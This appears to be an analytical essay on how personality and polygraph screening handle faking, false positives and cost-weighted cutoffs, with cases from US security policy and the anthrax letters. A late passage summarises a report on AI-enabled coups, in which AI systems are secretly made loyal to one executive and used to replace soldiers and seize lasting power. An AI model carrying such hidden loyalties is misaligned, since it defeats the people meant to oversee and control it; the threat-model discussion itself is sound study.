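Psychologists call it faking when people distort their answers on a questionnaire to make a good impression. They usually measure it by comparing average scores when people have a reason to fake and when they don't, and express the difference in standard deviations.

Most of the evidence from real applicants concerns the "Big Five", the broad traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, combined 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once when little was at stake. People gave moderately more flattering answers as applicants. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) puts the differences in that meta-analysis at 0.44 standard deviations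 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness. An older meta-analysis of 33 studies, *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006), compared applicants with non-applicants and found differences of 0.45 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for emotional stability, but only 0.11 for extraversion.

The amount of faking depends on the trait. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, tested 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria, first in a voluntary survey and later in the admission exam. Scores for emotional stability rose by more than 0.9 standard deviations, but those for agreeableness rose by only 0.19. More intelligent applicants shifted their answers more on emotional stability and conscientiousness. This fits the worry that clever people are better at faking, but intelligence combined with the other characteristics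 the researchers measured explained less than 7% of the variation in faking on any trait.

There is much less research on faking dark traits. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* (Walker, Double and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments in which researchers told people to make themselves look good. Psychopathy scores fell by 0.40 standard deviations on average. In separate analyses, the drop was 0.56 for primary psychopathy, which covers callousness and manipulation, and 0.96 for secondary psychopathy, which covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour. There were too few studies of narcissism and Machiavellianism to combine, and some of those scores moved in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected.

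One reason may be that people do not see every dark trait as a fault. *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Dinić and Boskovic in which 104 people in Serbia completed the Short Dark Tetrad twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job. When they answered as applicants, their psychopathy and sadism scores fell, their narcissism scores rose, and their Machiavellianism scores stayed the same. If real candidates behaved like this, a programme that added the four scores together would partly measure how much self-promotion a candidate thought appropriate. But the job was imaginary, and 87 of the 104 participants were women, so the pattern may differ among politicians.

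Ratings from acquaintances can also be distorted. Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self‐reports versus informant‐reports of Dark Triad personality*, had 834 students rate either themselves or an imagined friend. Students rating a friend lowered some Dark Triad scores by up to 1.35 standard deviations when told to make the friend look good, and raised some by up to 3.7 when told to make the friend look bad. They were following instructions and had no real friendship at stake, so the figures show how far ratings can move rather than how far they usually do. A screening programme that relied on acquaintances would still have to consider that a rival could make a harmless candidate look dangerous. Acquaintances may also be afraid to criticise someone who already has power over them.

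### What concealment does to the results

Suppose the dangerous candidates in the running example hide their trait well enough to lower the test's sensitivity from 80% to 40%, while harmless candidates answer as before.

| | Has the trait | Does not have the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test flags** | 4 | 99 | 103 |
| **Test clears** | 6 | 891 | 897 |

The test now catches 4 dangerous candidates and misses 6, and only 3.9% of the people it flags have the trait. The likelihood ratio of a flag has fallen from 8 to 4. A cleared candidate has about a 1 in 150 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 447 when nobody concealed anything and 1 in 100 before the test. The 4 it catches are probably the less careful ones, so the test may miss the people who would be most effective in office.

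Under the bell-curve model, dangerous candidates would have to lower their scores by about 1.1 standard deviations to halve the sensitivity to 40%. The average drop in the experiments on psychopathy was 0.40, which would reduce the sensitivity to about 67%. However, a drop of 1.1 is within the range that Walker and MacCann's students achieved when rating themselves. The 40% figure is therefore pessimistic for an average faker, but not for a skilled one with a great deal to gain.

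Faking does less damage if everybody does it equally. If all 1,000 candidates lowered their scores by 0.40 standard deviations, the test would flag about 7 of the dangerous candidates and 46 of the harmless ones, the same as with a stricter cutoff. A screener who knew the size of the shift could lower the cutoff by the same amount and restore the original results. Faking does more damage when some people fake more than others, because this changes the order in which the test ranks them.

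There is some evidence that personality tests predict less accurately when the stakes are higher. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues compared tests taken when little depended on the result, as with existing employees, with tests taken when a job did. They measured validity, the correlation between test scores and the outcome that the test should predict. In matched studies, it was 0.27 with low stakes and 0.12 with high stakes. If faking had inflated everyone's scores by the same amount, the correlation would not have changed. Loy and colleagues advise employers to treat accuracy figures from low-stakes studies as provisional until someone has tested real applicants.

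Other comparisons show a smaller loss. When Loy and colleagues compared unmatched studies, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.13. A separate meta-analysis of 80 pairs of samples found that tests kept between 64% and 72% of their validity when people had a motive to fake. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* reports no significant difference between employees and applicants at two large financial institutions, with nearly 3,000 people in each sample. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025) reviews recent research and concludes that faking lowers validity but that the tests remain useful. Useful here generally means that the tests help an employer choose better workers on average. A programme that looks for 10 dangerous people among 1,000 depends much more on the answers of a few extreme people, who have the most to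 hide.

Screeners can try to identify the fakers, but a test for faking is itself a screening test and also produces false positives. ITB Academic Tests considers the available methods unreliable, and notes that correcting personality scores with a scale for socially desirable answers often fails to improve validity and may reduce it. Preventing faking seems to work somewhat better. In forced-choice questionnaires, people must choose between statements that sound equally attractive, so they can't agree with everything flattering. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, found that these questionnaires resist faking, but that conscientiousness scores still rose by 0.49 standard deviations with the most resistant format. They also found less faking among real applicants than in experiments, so laboratory results may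 exaggerate the problem.

### How many people it takes to prove that a test is accurate

If a company's test flags none of 300 harmless people, that result doesn't justify advertising a false positive rate of zero, because the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, each person would have a 99% chance of being cleared, and the chance of clearing all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

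Statisticians call the general version of this calculation the rule of three. If something never happens among n people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3 divided by n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) *Missing data as data* attributes the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial, because a drug may still cause a side effect that none of a few hundred patients had.

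This uncertainty matters a great deal when the trait is rare. In the running example, a false positive rate of 1% would make more than half of the flags wrong, despite the perfect trial.

| False positive rate to rule out | Harmless people needed, with no false positives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.08% | 3,750 |

The last row is the false positive rate at which half of all flags would be correct if the base rate were 0.1%. With one false positive, the company would need about 4,700 people instead of 3,000 to show that its false positive rate is below 0.1%.

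The company must also know that these people are harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a study reports no harm from a drug, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Similarly, if 1% of 3,000 volunteers have the trait, about 30 of them are not harmless. A test with 80% sensitivity would flag 24 of them, and unless the researchers had a better way to identify the trait, they would record these correct flags as false positives. Results from 3,000 students, however carefully chosen, would also be a poor guide to the false positive rate among cabinet ministers.

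Sensitivity is even harder to establish, because it can only be measured in people confirmed to have the trait. If a test caught 8 of 10 known cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 44% to 97%. Narrowing this to five percentage points on either side of 80% would take about 250 cases. At a base rate of 1%, researchers would have to examine about 25,000 candidates to find that many. They would also need some method other than the test to decide who had the trait.

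There are far too few top leaders to measure a test's sensitivity among them directly. Even among 2,000 national leaders, a base rate of 1% would give only 20 cases, most of them dead and none of them ever tested. Researchers have to estimate sensitivity from prisoners, patients or ordinary managers, which reintroduces spectrum bias. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe the same difficulty in a study of hearing tests for children starting school. They knew the risk of recruiting cases and non-cases separately, but felt compelled to do it because hearing loss was so rare.

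### The dispute over measures that are hard to manipulate

Supporters of screening hope to prevent faking by measuring things that people cannot easily control. They suggest measuring the brain's response to frightened faces, changes in pupil size, and behavior in situations that test people's integrity without their knowledge. They argue that even imperfect screening is probably better than none, and that the expense would be acceptable because so few posts carry this much power.

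A psychologist whose doctoral research was on this problem replied that measures that are harder to manipulate also tend to be much noisier. He had expected behavioural tasks and analysis of people's writing to help substantially, but became much more pessimistic. In his view, questionnaires often predict an individual's behaviour better despite the faking, and a measure strong enough to replace them might require an unacceptable invasion of privacy. He also rejects the idea that the field is neglected and therefore likely to offer easy improvements, since psychologists have worked on faking for decades. Althaus and Baumann themselves note that the few personality tests based on performance rather than self-description seem to have low validity.

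The running example shows how much noise a screener should accept in exchange for resistance to faking. Even when dangerous candidates conceal the trait, the invented questionnaire catches 40% of them while flagging 10% of harmless candidates. Under the bell-curve model, a measure that nobody could fake would need an accuracy index of about 0.77 to do as well. With an index of 0.60 and the same 10% of harmless candidates flagged, it would catch about 18% of dangerous ones and wrongly flag more than 50 people for each dangerous person it caught.

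Supporters of physical measures reasonably reply that the questionnaire mostly catches people who fake badly, while a measure nobody can fake would catch skilled and unskilled liars equally often. If skilled liars are far more dangerous, catching two of them could be worth more than catching four unskilled ones. Supporters also concede that no physical measure is good enough alone and propose combining several, which would help only if the measures did not all make the same mistakes.

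The claim that noisy screening is better than none is harder to defend. Parties, employers and voters already screen candidates informally, so a new test has to improve on their judgement, and a weak test could lead to worse choices if people trusted it too much. The evidence for the physical measures is also thin. Some studies of pupil responses compared fewer than a hundred men in prisons or secure hospitals, the same unrepresentative cases that led Althaus and Baumann to distrust the existing tests.

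## Setting the cutoff by weighing the two kinds of error

Whoever runs a screening programme has to choose a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more dangerous candidates but also flags more harmless ones. Only a more accurate test can reduce both kinds of error at once.

The table shows the effect of moving the invented test's cutoff, assuming that the scores of dangerous and harmless candidates form bell curves of equal width.

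| Dangerous candidates caught, out of 10 | Dangerous candidates missed | Harmless candidates flagged, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 198 |
| 8 | 2 | 99 |
| 5 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 or 2 |

Catching each additional dangerous candidate means wrongly flagging more harmless ones than the last. Catching 5 instead of 2 adds about 5 wrong flags for each extra dangerous candidate. Catching 8 instead of 5 adds about 27 for each, and catching the ninth adds 99. Where to set the cutoff depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous candidate than to turn away a harmless one.

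### The decision rule

Let C(FP) be the cost of wrongly excluding a harmless candidate and C(FN) the cost of missing a dangerous one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Take a candidate who has the trait with probability p. Excluding this candidate is a mistake only if the candidate is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(FP). Appointing the candidate is a mistake only if the candidate is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C(FN). Exclusion is therefore the better choice when

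p × C(FN) > (1 − p) × C(FP)

which rearranges to

p > C(FP) ÷ [C(FP) + C(FN)]

If the two errors are equally bad, the programme should exclude only people who are more likely than not to have the trait, which is Meehl and Rosen's standard. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a wrong exclusion, the threshold falls to a 10% chance of having the trait, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, it falls to 1%.

The cutoff depends only on how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive, so nobody has to put a value on either error alone. This ratio, C(FN) ÷ C(FP), is the largest number of harmless candidates one would turn away to stop one dangerous candidate. A candidate should be excluded when the ratio is higher than the odds against that candidate having the trait.

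In the running example, those odds are 99 to 8 (about 12 to 1) for a flagged candidate and 891 to 2 (about 446 to 1) for a cleared one. The test should therefore change decisions only if a miss is between about 12 and 446 times as bad as a wrong exclusion. The next table gives the total harm from three policies across all 1,000 candidates, counting each wrong exclusion as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Appoint everyone | Exclude those flagged | Exclude everyone |
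|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 109 | 990 |
| 50 | 500 | 199 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,099 | 990 |

If a miss is 5 times as bad as a false positive, the programme does more harm than good and should exclude nobody, even the people it flags. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, even a candidate who passed is too risky. The ratio can be this high when a miss could lead to a catastrophe. Since somebody usually has to fill the post, such a high ratio is a reason to make the post less powerful.

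Within the range, the use of the test depends on the cost ratio. The odds against an untested candidate having the trait are 99 to 1, so someone with a cost ratio between 12 and 99 would appoint untested candidates, and uses the test to find people to exclude. Someone with a ratio between 99 and 446 would not appoint an untested candidate, and uses the test to find people who are safe enough to appoint.

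The range also depends on the base rate. If 4% of 1,000 candidates have the trait, the test flags 32 dangerous people and 96 harmless ones, and clears 8 dangerous people and 864 harmless ones. The range is then 3 to 108. A person who thinks a miss is 5 times as bad as a wrong exclusion should act on a flag at this base rate but ignore it at 1%.

C(FN) is the average harm from missing someone with the trait, and most people with the trait would never do anything terrible. At the invented rate used earlier, only 1 in 20 of them would do grave harm if given great power. If the rest did no harm, grave harm would have to be about 250 times as bad as a wrong exclusion to justify excluding anyone the programme flagged.

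### From the cost ratio to the cutoff

The range of 12 to 446 applies to a test that reports only whether it flagged someone. A programme that has the scores can do better by moving the cutoff. Flagged candidates have a 7.5% chance of having the trait on average, but they include both people with extreme scores and people who barely reached the cutoff. Under the bell-curve model, a candidate exactly at the cutoff has about a 1.6% chance, or odds of 62 to 1 against.

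The best cutoff is the score at which these odds equal the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a wrong exclusion. The original cutoff, which catches 8 dangerous candidates and flags 99 harmless ones, is therefore best for someone who thinks a miss is 62 times as bad as a wrong exclusion. The cutoff that catches 9 is best for someone who thinks a miss is about 158 times as bad, the one that catches 5 for someone who thinks it is about 10 times as bad, and the one that catches 2 for someone who thinks it is about twice as bad.

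Someone who considers a miss 10 times as bad as a wrong exclusion should reject the test at its original cutoff, where it flags 12 harmless candidates for every dangerous one it catches. But the same person could raise the cutoff until the test caught 5 dangerous candidates and flagged 17 harmless ones. They would accept up to 50 wrong exclusions to avoid 5 misses, and this cutoff would produce only 17. These figures depend on the model being right about extreme scores, which are the hardest to study because so few people have them.

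### What a wrong exclusion costs

A wrongly excluded person may lose a career as well as a post. Fienberg's committee cites a commission on FBI security, which found that the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. An unresolved case was enough to leave an officer in effect suspended, sometimes for years, without any finding that the officer was a spy. The commission described the effect on morale as devastating.

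After a false positive, the employer loses the person's work and has to find a replacement. In an appendix on decision analysis, Fienberg's committee argues that this does much less harm before hiring than after. A rejected applicant has to look for another job, and the government may have to hire someone slightly less qualified. An experienced employee has skills that are useful mainly in that job, so both sides lose what they have invested in those skills. The government must also train a replacement, and national security may suffer while the newcomer learns. The harm also depends on the occupation. Rejecting a nuclear physicist does more harm than rejecting an airport baggage screener, because the physicist has spent years training and both sides will find it harder to replace the other.

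This is a reason to screen people early, but it is harder to apply to candidates for great power. They don't have to be removed from a post they haven't yet taken, but a politician who is close to leading a government may have spent thirty years getting there and has few comparable jobs to turn to. A false positive would do less harm if the same person were tested at the start of that career, although the test would then have to predict behaviour decades ahead.

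A programme can also lose people before they take the test, since employees may resign and good applicants may stay away because they fear a false result. If 5% of the harmless candidates in the running example withdrew rather than take the test, the programme would lose about 50 of them in addition to those it wrongly flagged. Raising the cutoff would not bring them back unless they knew about the change and believed it. Those who stay may work less well under suspicion. A second commission, on security at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, reported severe morale problems among scientists there, many of whom did not believe the polygraph worked.

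Officials can also use a screening programme against opponents, as Althaus and Baumann feared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on Pentagon plans for polygraph tests and nondisclosure agreements. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, told the newspaper that the measures seemed meant more to ensure loyalty to the department's leaders than to catch foreign spies. Zaid is not neutral, since he represents people whom the administration has targeted. But a test that wrongly fails many people gives an agency a reason to investigate almost anyone.

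Well-connected people may be able to avoid being tested. According to Salon (2025), the Pentagon tested an admiral and a general in an earlier search for leakers, then stopped after a senior adviser complained to the White House that investigators had unfairly targeted him. A programme that screens powerful people would face this problem constantly.

An employer can select for loyalty without a test. FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026) describes a question on federal job applications about how the applicant would advance the president's agenda. A federal judge paused its use. Applicants knew what the question was about, but a biased personality test could select for loyalty without their noticing.

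### The case for tolerating few wrongful exclusions

Lawyers and psychiatrists have argued about false positives for decades, because many countries let the authorities confine people whom doctors consider dangerous. Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968), in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, imagined testing 100,000 people, 1 in 1,000 of whom will kill someone. Their test correctly classifies 95% of killers and 95% of everyone else. It flags 95 of the 100 killers and 4,995 people who would never kill anyone, or about 53 false positives for each killer (they print 54). They considered it clear that no one could justify confining all 5,090.

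Their argument rests on the maxim that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer. If this means a wrongful conviction is at least ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. At a base rate of 1%, a test would need a likelihood ratio of 990 for a flagged candidate to be that likely to have the trait, but the invented test has a likelihood ratio of 8.

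Livermore and colleagues also argue that a prediction is a worse reason to confine someone than a crime. A criminal chose to break the law, knowing the consequences, whereas a person whom a test labels dangerous may have done nothing. They add that society treated mentally ill people unequally. Researchers could already use background data to identify groups in which 50% to 80% of people would soon commit crimes, yet society left those groups free while confining mentally ill people on much weaker predictions.

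Later writers took up the same problem. Steadman (1980), in *Right Not To Be a False Positive*, examined clinical and statistical predictions of dangerousness in commitment decisions. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, rejects two arguments that would make false positives seem less serious for preventive measures in general.

Defenders of screening candidates can reply that nobody has a right to high office. Livermore and colleagues assume that involuntary confinement is the most serious loss of liberty a society can impose, but a rejected candidate goes home, keeps his property and can take other work. Parties and boards already turn down good candidates because of a poor interview or a rumour, and most people accept this. If losing one's freedom is a hundred times worse than losing a chance at office, then a weighting of the two errors that would be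 outrageous for confinement may be reasonable for appointments.

This reply is persuasive for appointed posts, but it has limits. In a democracy, people generally do have a right to stand for election, and voters have an interest in being able to choose them. A public finding that someone is malevolent also does more damage than an ordinary rejection, because it can affect every later job and friendship. And if many employers used the same test, the same harmless people would fail it repeatedly. Testing every candidate for a post would avoid singling people out, but the argument from equal treatment would still apply if the test wrongly flagged members of one group more often than others. Fienberg's committee considered it an unresolved possibility that the polygraph does this to some ethnic groups.

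The objection to false positives is therefore much weaker when they keep someone out of office than when they lead to confinement, but it still applies. It weakens further if the result stays confidential and leads to something milder than exclusion.

### Deterrence and friendly cutoffs

Fienberg's committee uses the term "suspicious" for a low cutoff, which catches most dangerous people but also flags many harmless ones. A "friendly" cutoff is high and flags very few people of either kind. Suspicious cutoffs make sense when wrong flags do little harm or misses do great harm. Several US agencies, including the Department of Energy, seemed to the committee to be using friendly cutoffs, because so few of their employees failed.

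A lenient cutoff catches few spies. In 2002 the FBI's director said that fewer than 1% of 700 staff given polygraph tests after the arrest of the spy Robert Hanssen still had unresolved results. The committee thought that if Hanssen had been tested three times under such a system during his 15 years of spying, he would probably have done considerable damage before anyone detected him.

The main argument for testing people this way is deterrence. An employee who expects a polygraph test may decide not to sell secrets, and a spy may decide not to apply, even if the test would have cleared them both. The committee expected deterrence to work better when people are unsure where the cutoff is, and to weaken considerably if everyone knows that nobody fails. It also thought random tests probably deter more than tests at fixed intervals, because people can't prepare for them in advance.

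Deterrence is plausible, but the committee found strikingly little scientific evidence about what produces it. Deterrence also depends on what people believe about the test, not on its accuracy. People running a programme that relies on deterrence therefore have a reason to exaggerate the test's accuracy and hide its cutoff, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the programme treats people fairly.

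The argument is weaker for dangerous personalities than for spying. Spying is a choice, so the risk of being caught can deter it, but the prospect of a test cannot stop someone from being callous. It could only discourage callous people from applying. Suppose half of the 10 dangerous candidates withdraw, along with 5% of the 990 harmless ones. The invented test would then flag 4 dangerous candidates and about 94 harmless ones. Because a smaller share of the remaining candidates is dangerous, only about 4% of flags would be correct, compared with 7.5% before. People who are confident they can fool a test may also be the least likely to withdraw.

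### What the US government did with the committee's advice

The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening employees with polygraphs in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department first tested about 800 people. Congress then directed it to cover 13,000, although the energy secretary said 800 would be enough. In 2001 Congress ordered a new programme and told the department to take the committee's findings into account.

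The committee found neither a strict nor a lenient cutoff acceptable, and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said that an agency that used the polygraph anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It also welcomed any policy that made security depend less on screening, for example by making secrets harder to steal.

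In April 2003 the department proposed to keep its programme, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Most public comments and senators from both parties were critical. Later that year the department's deputy secretary recommended mandatory screening for about 4,500 people, instead of potentially more than 20,000. The larger figure was the number of people the original plan could have covered, not the number the department had been testing. The final rule (Department of Energy, 2006) went further and ended general polygraph screening of applicants and employees without a specific cause. The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 tests for 2006 and 2007 followed from this rule.

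Under the rule, officials first review an employee's security file and other information. They can require a polygraph test if this review suggests undisclosed foreign contacts, if another agency demands one, or if they are investigating a specific incident. They can also select employees at random, which the department justified by citing the committee's remarks on deterrence. The department cannot dismiss people or deny them access to secrets solely because they failed the test. Critics wanted the department to drop the polygraph altogether, but it replied that Congress required it to have some kind of polygraph programme.

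Reviewing files first should raise the base rate among those tested and so make a failed test more informative. Random tests lack this advantage because nearly everyone selected will be loyal. The rule gives every eligible employee an equal chance of selection in each random draw, and it was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

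Other agencies did not follow this example. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Defense Department's polygraph tests more than doubled in a decade, to over 43,000 in one year around 2010, mostly to screen employees or applicants. Agencies have also recently used polygraphs more to find the sources of leaks. Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) lists the FBI and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security among them. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, September 2026) describes a search for people who had talked to journalists. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that some of the country's highest-ranking officers had to take the test.

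The polygraph is better suited to finding the source of a known leak than to general screening. But if one of 50 people was the source and the polygraph worked as well as the invented test, a person who failed would have only about a 14% chance of being the leaker. A former CIA officer writing in Defense One (2025) notes that scientific assessments published in 2019 reached the same conclusion about the polygraph as the committee had.

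### Who should set the cost ratio

Psychologists can estimate how many harmless people a test will flag at each cutoff, but research cannot establish how many harmless people it is worth turning away to stop one dangerous person. Fienberg's committee recommended that elected officials or their appointees make that decision, with help from specialists in decision-making.

The committee's appendix describes how such specialists might help. They would list the possible policies, such as no screening, some polygraph testing, or thorough background checks without a polygraph. For each policy they would estimate the financial cost and the numbers of remaining spies, false accusations and security violations. Officials who disagreed about the importance of these outcomes could then work from the same figures. The hardest figure to estimate would be the harm done by an undetected spy. Many of the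 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were low-level staff who needed money, but a successful spy can expose agents and give away invaluable technology.

Despite this sketch, the committee advised against a formal cost-benefit analysis to decide on polygraph screening. It considered the evidence too weak and saw no scientific way to weigh, for example, morale at a laboratory against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. The decision rule avoids some of this difficulty because officials do not need an exact ratio to decide whether a test is worth using. If they agree that a miss is between 20 and 300 times as bad as a wrong exclusion, the invented test is useful throughout that range. They would still have to narrow the range to choose a cutoff, because under the bell-curve model the best cutoff would flag about 34 harmless candidates at a ratio of 20 and about 290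 at a ratio of 300.

There are good reasons not to let the people who run the test choose the ratio. According to the appendix, specialists may keep outdated policies going and trust their own methods too much. They are also more likely to be blamed for clearing a dangerous person than for rejecting a safe one. Livermore and colleagues noted that psychiatrists and courts tended to hold patients until any possibility of danger had passed, to protect themselves from criticism. Similarly, a screener who clears a future tyrant will become notorious, but nobody will ever find out that a rejected candidate would have governed well. Screeners will therefore tend to set the cutoff too low.

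Elected officials have a different conflict of interest when the programme screens candidates for positions of power, because it would test them and their rivals. A government could lower the cutoff when a popular opponent was about to take the test, or raise it for an ally. The best protection is probably for a legislature to fix and publish the ratio, with support from several parties, before anyone knows who the candidates will be. The same ratio would apply to the legislature's own members when they seek those posts.

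## Allowing for one missed person with control of a catastrophic technology

The decision rule compares the harm of missing a dangerous person with the harm of turning away a harmless one. Some writers think a single miss could lead to millions of deaths, or to one dictator permanently ruling the whole world. If they are right, it may seem that a screening programme should exclude anyone who raises the slightest doubt.

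Whether that follows depends partly on how many people could cause the catastrophe. Only one person at a time can be head of government, but hundreds of laboratory workers may each have access to a lethal virus.

### One person in a decisive post

Suppose a government fills 25 very powerful posts by choosing at random from the 1,000 candidates in the running example. Ten of them have the trait, so the chance that at least one of the 25 has it is about 22%. If the government chooses only from the 893 candidates whom the test clears, 2 of whom have the trait, the chance falls to about 5.5%. (One of the two has an 868 in 893 chance of not getting a post, and the other then has an 867 in 892 chance. Multiplying these gives a 94.5% chance that neither gets one.)

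The test therefore removes about three-quarters of the risk. A better test that missed one dangerous candidate instead of two would lower the chance to 2.8%.

However, the risk builds up over time as the posts change hands. If 250 people eventually hold the 25 posts, and every new holder comes from a similar pool, the chance that at least one has the trait is about 92% without the test and 43% with it.

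### Many people with access

Suppose that everyone the test clears gets access to a technology that any one of them could use to cause a catastrophe. The programme then has to catch all 10 dangerous people. With a sensitivity of 80%, the chance of catching all 10 is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%, so the chance of missing at least one is about 89%.

To have a 90% chance of missing none of 10 dangerous people, a test would need a sensitivity of about 99%. With 100 dangerous people, it would need about 99.9%. By the rule of three, a company would have to test about 300 confirmed cases without missing any to show that its test's sensitivity was at least 99%.

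These figures assume that each miss is independent of the others. If one trick fools the test and all 10 people know it, the test will probably miss all of them.

A miss also won't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, since most people with the trait might never use their access to do harm. The next table shows the chance that at least one of the 10 will do harm, depending on what share of people with the trait would if they could.

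| Share of people with the trait who would act | Everyone has access | Only cleared people have access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 65% |
| All | 100% | 89% |

The test removes about four-fifths of the risk, much as it does for a single post, if few people with the trait would act on it, but it removes little if most of them would, because one missed person is enough to cause a catastrophe.

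People without the trait add to the risk too. The test clears 891 of them, and if 1 in 10,000 such people would act, there is about an 8.5% chance that at least one of the 891 would. Even a perfect test for the trait would not reduce this part of the risk.

### Why one miss could be so costly

Althaus and Baumann's worst case is a dictator whose rule never ends. They imagine a ruler like Stalin or Mao who has AI that reliably does what he wants and the technology to copy his mind into a computer so that, unlike them, he never has to die. If he controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain him. Althaus and Baumann also expect malevolent people in charge of an AI project to take more risks and ignore warning signs, so such people might cause a disaster by accident.

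Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how one person might gain that much power. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The chief executive of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself, and the army might then use them without knowing. A few insiders could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and hack computers. Once in power, the new ruler could replace even his allies with machines and might rule indefinitely.

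The report, published in April 2025, considers AI much more capable than the systems of that time. It makes no claim about how many people would try to seize power. One possible motive it lists is a belief that not seizing power would lead to a global catastrophe. Someone with that motive might score low on every dark trait and so pass a test for malevolence.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery that was easy enough for many people to use. Most people would never use it, but in any large population, a few would destroy a city out of hatred, for revenge, because of a delusion or just to see what happened. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at great cost to themselves. He thinks they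 plausibly number more than one person in a million, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide.

Bostrom estimates that halving this group would reduce the risk from such technologies by only about 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. Devastating civilisation might take one attacker or thousands. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so the number of attackers needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000. If the group shrinks from 8,000 people to 4,000, this prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, a range that covers about 8% of the possibilities on this scale. By the same calculation, if a test caught 80% of the group and everyone it caught was kept away from the technology, the risk would fall by about 18%.

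Bostrom is more hopeful about the first few years after a dangerous discovery, when only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use it. Screening applicants to those laboratories could make a real difference, and would give governments time to prepare other defences. But a dangerous applicant rejected in one country could apply to a laboratory in another with weaker rules.

The likelihood of these scenarios is uncertain. Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists to be discovered. A reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions whether small groups are becoming able to do more damage and says nobody has produced data showing such a trend. Althaus and Baumann concede that the long-term effects of past dictators are difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess. The Second World War may even have made the world more stable by leading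 to the United Nations.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone in the United States posted letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. He died in 2008, apparently by suicide, as prosecutors prepared to charge him.

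Ivins never stood trial, so his guilt is less certain than if he had been convicted. KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) reports that a scientific review found the scientific evidence insufficient on its own to establish where the anthrax came from. The reviewers also disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the knowledge to prepare the spores. They did not assess whether he was guilty.

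A federal judge authorised a separate panel of psychiatrists and other experts to study Ivins's medical records. Its 2011 report found the case against him persuasive, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). The panel concluded that he already had a long history of mental illness when he joined the laboratory in 1980. It also concluded that this history, if the Army had known about it, would have disqualified him from a security clearance and so from working with anthrax. CBS News' *Panel* notes that the panel was not fully independent, because its chairman had consulted with the FBI during the investigation.

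The Army could have found out about Ivins's psychiatric history. He left it off medical forms, but he did name a psychiatrist to whom he had revealed a dangerous side about a year before the laboratory hired him. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. According to NTI, a security organisation, panel member Schouten said in a talk that Ivins had written question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorders on his clearance forms. No one followed this up. His therapists had sent letters that should have caused alarm, but officials did not read them because they were long and hard to decipher.

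Nobody completed the check that might have flagged Ivins, so he was not a false negative in the usual sense. A more accurate personality test would not have helped if officials had not read the results. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel did not try to construct a profile of a typical bioterrorist, and none of its members believes that one exists.

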